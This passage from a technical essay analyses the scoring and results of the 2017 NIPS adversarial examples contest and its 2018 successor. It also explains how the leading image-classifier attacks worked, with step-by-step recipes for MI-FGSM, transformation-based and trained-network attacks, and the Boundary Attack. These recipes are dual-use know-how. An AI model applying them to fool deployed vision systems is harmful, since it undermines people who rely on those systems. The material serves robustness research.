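2. Run every attack on every batch, telling it the batch's ε.
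3. Project each returned image back to within ε of its clean image.
4. Run every defence on every image from every attack.
5. Set aside the attacks that failed to produce some images and the defences that failed to label some.
6. Compute the scores.

The projection in step 3 is the same clipping that I-FGSM applies after every round. Because of it, an attack could not gain by exceeding the limit and was not disqualified for a slight overshoot, though the projected image might no longer fool any classifier.

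All entries faced the same draw of limits. The final scores therefore combine results at four limits, which average 10/255, and are not directly comparable with success rates measured at 16/255. In his own tests, Sangxia Huang found that his attack did about as well at 12/255 as at 16/255 and somewhat worse at smaller limits. The fourth-placed team, iwiwi, writes in its part of the organisers' report that the limit, ε, could take 13 values, from 4/255 to 16/255 in steps of 1/255, but the evaluation algorithm in the same report lists only four.

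Each attack made one version of each image, and every defence classified that version. With 91 non-targeted attacks, 65 targeted attacks and 107 defences, a complete run required about 83 million classifications.

An attack scored nothing for any image it failed to return in time, and a defence scored nothing for any image it failed to label. The organisers used step 5 to stop attackers from gaining from images that made defences crash. If a defence failed on any input, it kept its own score, but the organisers did not use that defence to score attacks. They likewise left out unreliable attacks when they scored defences, because they wanted to measure only classification accuracy.

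### Average and worst-case scores

Let D be the set of defences that count, |D| their number, N the number of images, Iₖ the k-th image and yₖ its true label. Write a(I) for the image that attack a makes from I, and d(·) for the label that defence d gives. Square brackets stand for 1 if the statement inside them is true and 0 otherwise. The score of a non-targeted attack was

average score of a = (1 / (|D| · N)) · Σ_d Σₖ [d(a(Iₖ)) ≠ yₖ].

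This is the attack success rate, averaged over all defences. For a targeted attack, the condition in brackets becomes d(a(Iₖ)) = tₖ, where tₖ is the chosen wrong label. For a defence, the condition becomes d(a(Iₖ)) = yₖ, and the average is over all attacks that count, both targeted and non-targeted.

The organisers ranked the entries by these averages. After the contest they also computed

worst-case score of a = (1 / N) · min_d Σₖ [d(a(Iₖ)) ≠ yₖ],

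which is the attack's success rate against whichever defence resisted it best. A defence's worst-case score is its accuracy against the attack that hurt it most.

An invented example with two attacks, three defences and ten images shows how far the two scores can disagree. The middle columns give the number of images on which each attack fooled each defence.

| Attack | Defence 1 | Defence 2 | Defence 3 | Average score | Worst-case score |
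|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 9 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.1 |
| B | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0.60 | 0.6 |

Attack A would have won under the contest's rules. It is also the better choice against a defence picked at random from these three. Attack B is better for someone who expects the target to have the best defence available, because A almost never fools Defence 3.

### The results

TSAIL, a team from Tsinghua University, won all three tracks. These were the five best non-targeted attacks and the best baseline:

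| Rank | Team | Average score | Worst-case score | Median seconds per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | TSAIL | 0.782 | 0.136 | 423 |
| 2 | Sangxia | 0.777 | 0.341 | 421 |
| 3 | Stanford & Sun | 0.774 | 0.272 | 497 |
| 4 | iwiwi | 0.769 | 0.135 | 76 |
| 5 | toshi_k | 0.756 | 0.332 | 448 |
| 44 | Baseline (FGSM) | 0.346 | 0.017 | 17 |

The average scores of the top five attacks lie within three percentage points of each other, but their worst-case scores differ by up to a factor of 2.5. Sangxia's attack had the highest worst-case score of any attack. It fooled every defence included in the scoring on at least 1,706 of the 5,000 images, while TSAIL's attack fooled one defence on only 682. On average, the Sangxia and TSAIL attacks differed by about 24 images per defence.

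Targeted attacks did much worse than non-targeted ones. TSAIL won the targeted track with 0.402, and the best baseline scored 0.200. Every targeted attack had a worst-case score of zero, meaning that it never produced the chosen label against at least one defence. A non-targeted attack computed on a surrogate can miss its intended direction and still succeed by causing a different error, but a targeted attack succeeds only if the classifier outputs the chosen label.

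The defences show an even wider gap between the two scores:

| Rank | Team | Average accuracy | Worst-case accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | TSAIL | 95.3% | 11.8% |
| 2 | iyswim | 92.4% | 25.2% |
| 3 | Anil Thomas | 91.5% | 26.7% |
| 4 | erko | 91.2% | 29.2% |
| 5 | Stanford & Suns | 91.1% | 6.8% |
| 24 | Rafael Moraes | 87.2% | 53.6% |
| 56 | Best baseline | 77.3% | 1.9% |

At least one attack caused the winning defence, TSAIL's, to misclassify 88% of the images. Rafael Moraes's entry, ranked 24th, had the highest worst-case accuracy of any defence. Its average accuracy was 8 percentage points lower than TSAIL's, but its worst-case accuracy was 42 points higher.

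The baseline's 1.9% is probably explained by the attackers' choice of surrogates. The baseline was a public network, and TSAIL, Sangxia and iwiwi all used a network of that kind as one of theirs. So although the attackers had no access to the submitted programs, they had nearly full access to this baseline.

### How many programs counted

Kurakin and colleagues report both raw scores, which count points, and normalised scores, which divide those points by the maximum possible. TSAIL's non-targeted attack earned 410,363 points and a normalised score of 0.781644, so the maximum was 525,000 points, or 5,000 images times 105 defences. Two of the 107 defences therefore did not count towards the attack scores, presumably because they failed to label some images.

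The same division for TSAIL's defence, 691,044 points by a score of 0.953164, gives 725,000, which is 5,000 images times 145 attacks. So 11 of the 156 attacks dropped out. The team iyswim writes that its defence scored 0.924 against 156 attacks, but with that many attacks its 669,555 points would give a score of only 0.858. At least 54 of the 145 attacks must have been targeted, since there were 65 targeted attacks and only 11 attacks dropped out in total.

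### What an average over the pool rewards

Every defence counted equally in an attack's score, however weak it was. About half of the 107 defences ranked below a publicly available baseline. An attack could get much of its score from these weak defences, and raising its success rate against one of them from 90% to 100% earned as many points as raising it against one of the best defences from 10% to 20%.

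The average also doesn't show how the successes were spread across defences. TSAIL's two scores, 0.782 and 0.136, could come from an attack that fooled 104 defences on about 79% of images and the remaining one on 14%. Nearly the same scores could come from an attack that fooled 78 defences on every image and the other 27 on only 14%. The two attacks would pose very different threats to a well-defended system.

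Near-copies of a defence in the pool can also change the ranking. On the defence that best resisted TSAIL's attack, TSAIL earned 682 points. Sangxia must have earned at least 1,706 there, since that was his lowest result on any defence. If three more teams had submitted copies of that defence, Sangxia would have gained at least 3,072 points on TSAIL, enough to overcome its overall lead of 2,514 with both attacks unchanged. Such copies were plausible because many teams started from the same public networks. The second-placed defence, for example, was a downloaded network with random resizing and padding added in front of it.

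Like any plain success rate, the average also counts errors that a defence makes on clean images. One of the sample programs given to entrants was an "attack" that copied each image unchanged, and its score is the average error rate of the defences on clean images. Suppose a defence mislabels 2 of 10 clean images, and an attack leaves those 2 mislabelled and causes errors on 5 of the other 8. The attack scores 0.7 under the contest's formula, but its success rate on the images that the defence labelled correctly when clean is 5/8, or 0.63.

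The effect can be large, because training for robustness often lowers clean accuracy. *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2018) reports that a standard 152-layer network misclassified 21% of clean ImageNet validation images after ordinary training and 38% after adversarial training. Against the adversarially trained network, copying those images unchanged would score 0.38, more than the FGSM baseline averaged in the contest.

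The contest's own photographs were probably much easier. TSAIL's defence labelled 95.3% of the attacked images correctly, so it is unlikely to have mislabelled many more than 5% of the clean ones. The organisers' labelling method may explain this. If they dropped the photographs that their classifier had mislabelled, only those that an ordinary network gets right would have remained.

Clean errors should not have changed the order of the attacks much, since they gave every attack roughly the same bonus. They matter more for the order of the defences, because a clean error loses a defence points against nearly every attack, while a weakness to one attack loses it points only against that attack. The FGSM baseline, which takes a single gradient step, ranked 44th of 91 non-targeted attacks, so about half of them did worse. Against such weak attacks, a defence's accuracy depends a good deal on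 how well it does on nearly clean images. Rafael Moraes's lower average may come partly from clean errors and partly from weaknesses to mild attacks, and the published scores do not separate the two.

### Giving strong opponents more weight

One participant rescored the contest with a method resembling PageRank, which Google developed to rank web pages. In PageRank, a link counts for more if it comes from a highly ranked page. Similarly, in the rescored contest, fooling a defence counts for more if that defence resists strong attacks, and an attack is strong if it fools good defences. These definitions are circular, but a computer can solve them by starting with equal weights and updating them until they settle.

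A simple version, applied to the invented example above, reverses the order of attacks A and B. Averaged over the two attacks, the three defences have accuracies of 0.20, 0.25 and 0.65. If each defence's weight is its share of the total, Defence 3 has 59% of the weight, and A's score falls from 0.67 to 0.45 while B's stays at 0.60. The method then weights the attacks by their new scores, recomputes the defences' accuracies, and repeats the process. A's score settles at about 0.47.

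In the real contest, the rescoring put iwiwi, a team from the Japanese company Preferred Networks, ahead of the three teams that had beaten it on the average and into first place. The team had trained a neural network to produce the altered images directly, which is also why its program needed only 76 seconds per batch. In *NIPS’17 Adversarial Learning Competition*, team member Akiba takes the result as a sign that the attack was especially effective against the top defences. He thinks they were less able to stop it because it was so different from the other attacks.

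*Feature Denoising* provides some independent support for this. It ran the five best attacks against TSAIL's winning defence, and the two most damaging were those of iwiwi and toshi_k, ranked fourth and fifth. But iwiwi also had the lowest worst-case score of the top five, so at least one defence resisted its attack very well. Its attack can still do best under the PageRank-like score because that score adds up results over many defences, while the worst-case score depends on a single one. TSAIL therefore ranks first by average score, Sangxia by worst-case score and iwiwi by the PageRank-like score.

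The same problem occurs in ordinary tournaments. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) points out that a player's rating rises if someone enters many copies of an opponent it beats. The paper proposes Nash averaging, which treats the table of results as a game. For this contest, one player would choose an attack and the other a defence. The method looks for a mixture of choices for each player such that neither could do better by switching, picks the most evenly spread mixture if there are several, and scores every entry against it. Copies of a defence then share its weight, so adding more of them doesn't change the attacks' scores.

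Such a change can alter who ranks first. Plain averages had put the best programs that play Atari video games ahead of human players, but the two tied when Balduzzi and colleagues rescored the programs. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) notes that Nash averaging was a more general rediscovery of maximal lotteries, an older method from voting theory. It adds that later extensions to games with more than two players do not guarantee that copies have no effect.

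A cruder solution is to ignore weak opponents. *Adversarial Vision Challenge* (Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, 2020) describes a 2018 contest that scored attacks only against the five best models. It also scored models against the best attacks, so neither group could be scored first, and the organisers found the best of both through a series of elimination rounds.

### Scoring a defence image by image

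The worst-case score can still overstate how well a defence works, because it is calculated as if the attacker used one attack program on every image. An attacker may be able to pick the best program for each image, and Ian Goodfellow, one of the contest's organisers, later argued that researchers should score defences that way. *New CleverHans Feature* (Goodfellow, 2018) gives an example with two images and two attacks, where the first attack fools the model only on the first image and the second only on the second. Each attack has a success rate of 50%, so the worst-case accuracy is 50%. An attacker who can choose between them for each image fools the model on both, and the accuracy is zero.

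The gap can grow with more attacks. If each of the contest's 145 attacks had fooled a defence on a different 1/145 of the images, the defence's average and worst-case accuracy would both have been 99.3%, even though every image had a version that fooled it. The contest's worst-case scores are therefore only upper limits on the share of images that a defence classified correctly under every attack. That share is at most 53.6% for Rafael Moraes's defence and at most 11.8% for TSAIL's.

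It is less clear how much this matters in practice. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends scoring per image, but also says that the strongest single attack often comes very close to the per-image result. A 2018 successor to the contest adopted the stricter rule, counting an image as correct only if the defence correctly labelled every attack's version of it. *Feature Denoising* found that, under this rule, the 2017 winning defence was right on 0.04% of images against the five best attacks of 2017, and on 13.4% when iwiwi's and toshi_k's attacks were excluded. These tests used ordinary ImageNet images and ε = 32/255, twice the contest's highest limit, so the 0.04% is not directly comparable with the 11.8% from the contest.

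In the 2018 successor, the winning defence kept 50.6% accuracy under the strict rule against 48 unknown attacks at that limit. The runner-up kept 40.8%, so the rule does not reduce every defence's accuracy to zero. All the other defences scored below 10%, many of them below 1%.

Per-image scoring assumes an attacker who can try several attacks and see which one works, which the 2017 entrants could not do. The per-image score is therefore a better measure of a defence's remaining weaknesses than of what any one contest program would have achieved. Goodfellow suggests that an attacker without feedback could instead choose the version that fools the most surrogates and hope that it also fools the target.

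### How much a tournament can settle

Tournaments are most informative about how defences fail. One attack fooled the winning defence on 88% of the photographs, although its team had never seen the final defences or images. That defence was not robust at the contest's perturbation limits under any scoring rule. The contest also showed on a large scale that non-targeted attacks transfer. With about five seconds per image and no feedback, the leading attacks fooled an average defence more than three-quarters of the time, on a mix of limits that were mostly below 16/255.

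Success in a tournament is weaker evidence, because a defence that stayed correct on 53.6% of images against the most damaging of 145 attacks may do far worse against an attack designed for it. Brendel and colleagues, who include one of the 2017 organisers, write that the earlier contest tested models only against generic adversarial examples, and that defending against those is "much simpler" than resisting attacks made for a specific model. Kurakin and colleagues nevertheless concluded from the 95% average that practical applications may be able to reach reasonable robustness when attackers cannot see the model. That seems optimistic, because roughly half of the non-targeted attacks behind that average were weaker than FGSM, and a real attacker could use the one that brought the winning defence down to 11.8%.

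Small differences in rank mean little. If each image had fooled either all the defences or none, chance variation in which 5,000 photographs were chosen would give TSAIL's score a standard error of about 0.6 percentage points, more than its 0.5-point lead over Sangxia. The real uncertainty is smaller, because images usually fool some defences and not others, and because both attacks used the same photographs. But the published totals are not enough to tell whether the lead would hold on a second set of images.

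The contest also ranked whole programs. The leading attacks differed in their surrogates, number of steps and how they computed each step, and no team entered versions of its program with one part removed. The scores alone therefore don't show which of these choices made an attack transfer well.

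## How the leading contest programs worked

Several of the leading teams published their code and their own tests, which help explain what the scores don't show. While running, a program could check only whether an altered photograph fooled its own surrogate classifiers, which can be a poor guide to whether it will fool others.

### Why more rounds can make an attack worse

An attack that fools its surrogate more often may fool other models less often. In *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2018) computed attacks on Inception v3, a public ImageNet network, with a perturbation limit of 15/255. FGSM, which takes a single step, fooled Inception v3 on 64.6% of images and a related network, Inception v4, on 23.5%. I-FGSM, which recomputes the gradient every round, fooled Inception v3 on 99.9% but Inception v4 on only 14.8%. Every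 network labelled all the clean images correctly, so these rates include only errors caused by the attacks.

Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Discovering Adversarial Examples with Momentum*, explain the pattern as underfitting and overfitting. FGSM underfits because the slopes at the clean image are a poor guide to how the surrogate behaves further away. I-FGSM overfits because it follows the surrogate's slopes closely. Two networks trained for the same task tend to have similar decision boundaries near a photograph, but each also has small pockets of error that the other lacks, and I-FGSM's search can end in one of the surrogate's pockets.

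Dong and colleagues compare making an adversarial example to training a model. The surrogates correspond to the training data, and transfer corresponds to doing well on new data. If the comparison holds, the usual remedies for overfitting should also help an attacker: more data, random variation in the data and steadier optimisation. The leading entries used all of these in different combinations.

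### The winning attack, line by line

TSAIL, whose members wrote the momentum paper, won with the momentum iterative fast gradient sign method (MI-FGSM). It works as follows:

1. Start from the clean image x₀, with a running total g₀ = 0. Set the number of rounds T to 10 and the step size α to ε/T.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image, ∇J(xₜ).
3. Update the running total: gₜ₊₁ = μgₜ + ∇J(xₜ)/‖∇J(xₜ)‖₁.
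4. Move every colour value by α in the direction of the total's sign: xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁)).
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until T rounds are complete.

The symbol ‖·‖₁ means the sum of the absolute values of all the slopes, so the division in step 3 gives every round's gradient the same total size. The decay factor μ sets how much of the earlier total is kept. TSAIL used μ = 1.0, which keeps all of it, so g is the sum of all the normalised gradients so far. Ten steps of ε/10 cannot add up to more than ε, so the clip only has to keep values between 0 and 1.

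The invented example below follows two colour values through three rounds. The limit is 16/255, and each round moves a value by 1.6 steps on the 255-step colour scale.

| Round | Slopes | Normalised slopes | Running total g | Total change (colour steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.003, −0.001 | 0.75, −0.25 | 0.75, −0.25 | +1.6, −1.6 |
| 2 | −0.010, −0.030 | −0.25, −0.75 | 0.50, −1.00 | +3.2, −3.2 |
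| 3 | −0.300, −0.100 | −0.75, −0.25 | −0.25, −1.25 | +1.6, −4.8 |

In round 2 the first value's slope turns negative. I-FGSM would lower that value immediately, but MI-FGSM keeps raising it because the positive slope from round 1 still outweighs the new one. MI-FGSM starts lowering the value only in round 3, when the accumulated negative slopes outweigh the positive one.

The example also shows why the attack divides the slopes before adding them. The slopes grow a hundredfold over the three rounds, which can happen in practice because the slopes of cross-entropy grow as the model loses confidence in the true label. If the attack added the raw slopes, the totals after round 2 would be −0.007 and −0.031. The first round would barely affect the totals, and the first value would reverse direction as it does in I-FGSM.

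### Eight surrogates treated as one

TSAIL computed these gradients on eight public networks at once. Four were trained normally (Inception v3, Inception v4, Inception-ResNet v2 and a ResNet). The other four were adversarially trained, three of them on adversarial examples made from several models. The attack computed a single loss from a weighted sum of the networks' logits. Seven networks each had a weight of 1/7.25 (about 14%), and the eighth, an earlier adversarially trained version of Inception v3, had a weight of 0.25/7.25 (about 3%).

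The sources differ on how many layers the entry's ResNet had. The later version of the momentum paper lists 152, while Kurakin and colleagues list 101. The eight-network ensemble in the momentum paper's first version also includes a 101-layer ResNet. Anyone reproducing the entry exactly would need to check the code.

An attacker could also average the networks' probabilities, or compute each network's loss separately and average the losses. These methods differ in how much each surrogate influences the attack. Suppose that on a two-class task, one surrogate gives the true label a probability of 0.99 and another gives it 0.5. The slopes of each loss are proportional to one minus that probability, so averaging the losses scales the first surrogate's slopes by 0.01 and the second's by 0.5. The attack then works mostly on the second surrogate, which it has already nearly fooled. Averaging the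 logits produces a single probability, here about 0.91, and scales both surrogates' slopes by 0.09.

Dong and colleagues compared the three methods by attacking three ordinary networks and testing on a fourth. When the attacks used momentum, averaging the logits beat averaging the probabilities by 2.6 to 4.6 percentage points and averaging the losses by 4.4 to 8.7. This advantage was modest, and other teams did well without averaging logits. FatFingers, which came third in the targeted track, found that averaging losses worked better than averaging probabilities for targeted attacks.

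### How much momentum and extra surrogates each contribute

In the momentum paper, Dong and colleagues varied the decay factor from 0 to 2, with Inception v3 as the only surrogate. At 0, the method is the same as I-FGSM. Success on unseen networks peaked at around 1.0, the value in TSAIL's winning entry. This experiment comes close to testing TSAIL's program with parts removed, which the contest did not do.

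The number of rounds matters less when the attack uses momentum. In a test with eight surrogates, I-FGSM made VGG-16, a network outside the ensemble, misclassify 59.5% of images after 4 rounds but only 42.8% after 20. With momentum, the rate rose from 74.0% to 77.9% over the same rounds. Most of the benefit came by round 4, so the contest's time limit, which held TSAIL to 10 rounds, probably did not weaken its attack much.

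The table gives the share of images on which attacks computed on other networks fooled Inception v3. The single-surrogate figures are from Xie and colleagues. The last row is from Dong and colleagues, who used different images, fewer rounds and a limit of 16/255 instead of 15/255, so comparing the two papers gives only a rough idea of what the extra surrogates add.

| Surrogates | I-FGSM | MI-FGSM |
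|---|---|---|
| Inception v4 | 22.0% | 51.1% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 22.2% | 53.5% |
| ResNet-152 | 20.8% | 50.1% |
| All three | 72.1% | 87.9% |

Adding surrogates raised the success rate by about 50 points without momentum and by about 35 points with it. Momentum added about 30 points to an attack on one surrogate, but only 16 points to an attack on three. Momentum and additional surrogates seem to correct partly the same problem, with the surrogates correcting more of it. The different settings could explain some of the gap, but are unlikely to explain most of it.

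The reason momentum works is less certain. Dong and colleagues found that successive changes to the image pointed in more similar directions with momentum, which fits their idea that it carries the search past small regions where only the surrogate makes mistakes. They also mention a simpler possibility, that some of the gain may come from using more of the allowance. A value that keeps moving in one direction ends up further from where it started, so momentum produces a larger L2 distance within the same L∞ limit. Momentum also helped when they limited L2 distance instead, but this does not rule out the simpler explanation, because steps that partly cancel also leave some of an L2 allowance unused.

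### Random transformations and smoothed gradients

Sangxia Huang's second-placed attack had no momentum. It was a version of I-FGSM that looked at the image slightly differently every time it computed a gradient. Each round went through these steps:

1. Add random noise to the current image.
2. Apply a few random projective transformations, which distort a picture as if someone were looking at it from a slightly different angle. Eight numbers define each transformation.
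3. Compute the gradient of the loss for each transformed copy on each surrogate in use, trace it back through the transformation to the original pixels, and average the results.
4. Move each value by that round's step size in the direction of the average's sign, and clip.

This average tends to cancel out changes that depend on exactly how the pixels line up with one network, leaving those that work across many views.

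Sangxia's loss used a classifier's guess in place of the true label. If that guess is wrong, the attack pushes the image away from the wrong label and may make the true label more likely. An attacker can accept this risk when the classifier is usually right.

The attack used seven surrogates, two of them adversarially trained, but not all of them in every round. It typically fooled undefended networks within three or four rounds and took longer to fool adversarially trained ones. Including a network that was already fooled took time and brought little benefit, so Sangxia fixed the step size and the set of surrogates for each round in advance, tuning this schedule by trial and error on the development images. The program dropped networks at the point where they had usually been fooled in development, without checking whether they had been fooled on the current photograph.

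With ε = 16/255, the attack fooled Inception v4 on 91.7% of images and two adversarially trained versions of Inception v3 on 62.8% and 58.1%. None of these three networks was among the surrogates. Sangxia chose the 18,000 test images because Inception v3 labelled them correctly, so the rates for other networks include some clean errors. TSAIL's method, with six surrogates and 20 rounds, fooled the same two adversarially trained networks on 37.6% and 40.3% of images when Dong and colleagues held out each in turn. The two tests used different images, and clean errors may explain part of the gap. Still, the gap is consistent with the contest's worst-case scores, where Sangxia's attack was well ahead of TSAIL's.

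A later experiment shows the effect of random transformations without the rest of Sangxia's program. Members of iyswim turned the random resizing and padding from their second-placed defence into an attack. In experiments by Xie and colleagues, the attack resizes and pads the image with a probability of one half before computing each gradient. Adding this step to MI-FGSM on Inception v3 raised success on Inception v4 from 36.6% to 63.9%. With several surrogates, the attack averaged 73.0% success against top defences and official baselines from the 2017 contest, 6.6 points more than TSAIL's winning attack.

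The fifth-placed entry, which toshi-k describes in *Kaggle NIPS Competitions 2017*, was simpler. It ran I-FGSM for 15 rounds with three surrogates and blurred the gradient before each step so that neighbouring pixels changed together. Smooth changes should survive defences that blur or resize the image, which may remove fine-grained ones. Team erko, whose defence came fourth, found that a filter over two-by-two pixel blocks cut one adversarially trained network's error from 95% to 39% against an attack without smoothing. The team also reports that smoothed attacks developed during the contest could fool such defences 50% to 60% of the time. Among the top five, toshi-k's entry had the second-highest worst-case score, with fewer than half as many surrogates as TSAIL.

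Both Sangxia and toshi-k found that these techniques suited non-targeted attacks much better than targeted ones. Smoothing sometimes weakened toshi-k's targeted attack but did not weaken the non-targeted one. Random transformations severely reduced the success of Sangxia's targeted attack even on his own surrogates, though the images usually still received some wrong label. Both techniques fit the change less precisely to the surrogate, but a non-targeted attack can tolerate this because any of 999 wrong labels is acceptable.

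### A network that produces the attack

The fourth-placed team, iwiwi, did most of its work before the contest's clock started. It trained a neural network, which it called an attack network, to take in a photograph and output the change to make. Akiba describes the training as a loop:

1. The attack network alters a photograph.
2. An existing classifier labels the result.
3. The gradient of the classifier's loss shows how each pixel should move to raise that loss.
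4. The same gradient, traced further back, shows how to adjust the attack network's parameters so that it produces a more damaging change next time.

The same network parameters are used for all photographs, whereas MI-FGSM starts over for each one. Baluja and Fischer had proposed such networks in 2017 under the name adversarial transformation networks. They trained theirs partly to keep the change to the image small. iwiwi built a limit on the change into the network, so that its output could never exceed ε, and used a much larger network. iwiwi trained it on 128 graphics processors, with the classifiers spread among them.

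The team trained its attack network to maximise the summed losses of eight classifiers, four of them adversarially trained. The network had a separate set of outputs for each of 13 perturbation limits, because an attack at 4/255 may need a different pattern rather than a fainter copy of the one at 16/255. It also took as input a "gradient hint", the gradient of an adversarially trained Inception-ResNet v2 at the clean image.

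The program took 76 seconds per batch, compared with 423 for TSAIL's. Akiba attributes this speed to using only forward calculations, without the repeated gradients of other entries. However, the hint does require one gradient per image, and the instructions iwiwi published with the code include downloading the classifier that supplies it. TSAIL needed 80 gradients per image, from ten rounds on eight networks.

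The altered images look unlike those of other attacks. Patterns like the edges of jigsaw pieces replace fine textures such as a panda's fur. Many classifiers then label the image "jigsaw puzzle", one of ImageNet's classes, even though the attack had no specified target label. Apparently, this wrong label was easy to produce in many classifiers and from many photographs, so training made a non-targeted attack behave much like a targeted one.

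### The 2018 contest

In 2018 the security event GeekPwn ran the Competition on Adversarial Attacks and Defenses (CAAD), the successor to the 2017 contest. The rules were similar, and entrants could build on code that the 2017 teams had published. But the perturbation limit was now fixed at 32/255, twice the old maximum, and programs had 1,000 seconds for 1,000 images, or one second per image instead of five, though on a faster graphics processor.

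*CAAD 2018* (Sharma, Le and Alzantot, 2018) describes the entry that won the non-targeted track. The team first submitted TSAIL's program, which had won in 2017, to the development round, where it came seventh. To fit the new time limit, they had cut its rounds from ten to seven rather than drop any of its eight surrogates.

They then switched to an adversarial transformation network trained for a limit of 16/255. This was presumably the network iwiwi had released, since they write that they lacked the resources to train one for the targeted track. Their own contribution was to double its output, which takes almost no time and uses the full 32/255. Doubling relies on a larger change in a harmful direction usually doing more harm when any error counts. The table gives the share of the 1,000 development images that each model misclassified.

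| Model | Clean images | TSAIL's attack, 7 rounds | Trained network, doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 3.1% | 100% | 100% |
| NASNet (not a surrogate) | 1.9% | 92.9% | 100% |
| TSAIL's 2017 defence | 1.7% | 69.9% | 100% |
| iyswim's 2017 defence | 2.9% | 71.5% | 99.9% |
| Sharma's "2 MSB" defence | 10.7% | 60.4% | 98.0% |
| Sharma's "Dropout" defence | 22.2% | 60.8% | 66.7% |

The first column shows that the contest's photographs were easy to classify when clean. In the last column, the best defence of 2017 failed on every photograph at twice the limit its developers had prepared for. Sharma and colleagues attribute the difference between the attacks to time. The trained network was optimised in advance, while TSAIL's method had to do all of its optimisation within one second per image.

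"2 MSB" keeps only the two most significant bits of each colour value, leaving four possible levels, and "Dropout" deletes random pixels and fills them in from their neighbours. Sharma's team entered a version of "2 MSB" with added random noise as its defence. The team knew that its attack made classifiers label images "jigsaw puzzle", so it also programmed the defence to return its second choice whenever "jigsaw puzzle" was its first. This raised the defence's accuracy against the team's attack from 23.8% to 42.0% without lowering its accuracy on the clean development images.

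Trained networks also took second and third place. Dong, Zhang and Yu (2018), in *CAAD 2018*, trained theirs against ten classifiers and added random noise to each altered image before passing it to the classifiers. In a test with Inception v3 as the only surrogate and ε = 16/255, the noise raised the fooling rate on two adversarially trained networks from 58% and 47% to 83% and 80%. MI-FGSM reached 13% and 11% on the same networks. The fooling rate here is the share of images whose label changes, whether or not the original label was right. Their second-placed entry also stopped training against a classifier once the wrong label led by 0.9 in probability, which serves the same purpose as Sangxia's schedule.

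Besides rewarding speed, the new rules probably favoured trained networks by setting the limit at 32/255 for every image, because such networks are weak at low limits. When Dong, Zhang and Yu varied the limit, their network did poorly at 2/255 to 6/255 and overtook MI-FGSM on an unseen model only above 8/255. In 2017 the limits ran from 4/255 to 16/255, and iwiwi came fourth. The network's changes were also more fragile than MI-FGSM's when the image was enlarged, shrunk and restored. This cut the network's success on Inception-ResNet v2 from 93% to 34%, while MI-FGSM's fell from 38% to 25%.

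### What the successful entries share

The documented entries differed in almost every detail of how they computed a change, but all of them used several surrogates, some adversarially trained. Nearly all also added a step to stop the change from fitting those surrogates too closely.

| Entry | Surrogates | Adversarially trained | How it computes the change | Guard against overfitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
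| TSAIL, 1st in 2017 | 8 | 4 | 10 rounds | momentum |
| Sangxia, 2nd in 2017 | 7 | 2 | scheduled rounds | noise and random transformations |
| iwiwi, 4th in 2017 | 8 | 4 | trained network | training on many photographs |
| toshi_k, 5th in 2017 | 3 | 2 | 15 rounds | smoothed gradients |
| Dong, Zhang and Yu, 2nd in 2018 | 10 | 2 | trained network | noise during training |

The use of several surrogates has lasted: Wang and colleagues still report in 2026 that combining them effectively boosts transfer.

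The mix of surrogates may matter as much as their number. In tests reported by Kurakin and colleagues, team erko computed attacks on seven ordinary networks, on four adversarially trained ones, and on a mixture of both. The attack on ordinary networks fooled Inception v4, an ordinary network it had not used, on 80.6% of images, but fooled an adversarially trained Inception-ResNet v2 on only 23.8%. The attack on adversarially trained networks fooled Inception v4 on 21.9% and the adversarially trained network on 94.4%. Changes that fool one kind of network thus tend not to fool the other. The mixture was less successful on Inception v4 than the attack on ordinary networks, at 62.5%, but it fooled the adversarially trained network, which was one of its surrogates, on 95.0% of images.

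In 2017 the attackers could guess quite well which networks defenders would use, because adversarial training on ImageNet took too much computation for most teams and defenders relied on the few networks that others had released. Sharma and colleagues write that TSAIL chose its surrogates mainly by how likely defenders were to use them. All four 2017 entries in the table attacked the adversarially trained Inception-ResNet v2, which the second-placed defence also used as its classifier.

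Some of the attacks that the contest counted as transfer were therefore close to white-box attacks, except that the attacker didn't know the defense's preprocessing. When Dong and colleagues left that network out of their ensemble, MI-FGSM fooled it on 23.3% of images, compared with at least 99% for the networks in the ensemble. A privately trained robust network would probably have been much harder to fool.

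## Contests and experiments in which the attacker may query the model

An attacker who may query the target can use each answer to choose the next image, and does not have to guess which networks the developers used. Labels alone are harder to work with than class scores because, as *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) points out, the label usually changes only when an image crosses the decision boundary or comes near it. Elsewhere, the attacker gets the same label whether or not a change to the image helped.

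### Starting from a wrong answer

Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, got around this by working backwards. Most attacks push the clean image until its label changes. Their Boundary Attack starts from an image that the model already gets wrong, however strange it looks, and moves it towards the clean image. The non-targeted version works as follows:

1. Draw every colour value at random from 0 to 255. If the model happens to give this noise the photograph's true label, draw again.
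2. Add a small random change to the current image, and adjust the result so that it is as far from the clean image as before. This is a sideways move.
3. If the label is still wrong, take a small step towards the clean image.
4. Keep the new image if the model still gets it wrong. Otherwise return to the previous one.
5. Repeat from step 2.

The attack adjusts both step sizes as it runs. Where the boundary is nearly flat, about half of the sideways moves should leave the label wrong. If far fewer do, the moves are too long for the boundary's curve, and the attack shortens them. The steps towards the clean image also shrink as the altered image gets closer to it, and the attack ends when their size approaches zero.

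On ResNet-50, an ImageNet network, the attack's final changes were smaller than those of Carlini and Wagner's attack and slightly larger than DeepFool's, although both use gradients. The typical change was about 0.08 of a colour step per value, assuming a 0-to-1 scale, so rounding to whole colour values would erase most of it. The attack needed about 1.2 million queries per image, while DeepFool needed 7 predictions and 37 gradients. Most of those queries went into shrinking a change that was already too faint to notice.

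Masking a model's gradients does not stop attacks that don't use them. Defensive distillation, for example, trains a network on another network's softened probabilities, which makes the gradients of the cross-entropy loss vanish. FGSM, which relies on gradients, failed against a distilled CIFAR-10 network, but the Boundary Attack, which does not, fooled it with changes only about 1.5 times as large as it needed for an ordinary network.

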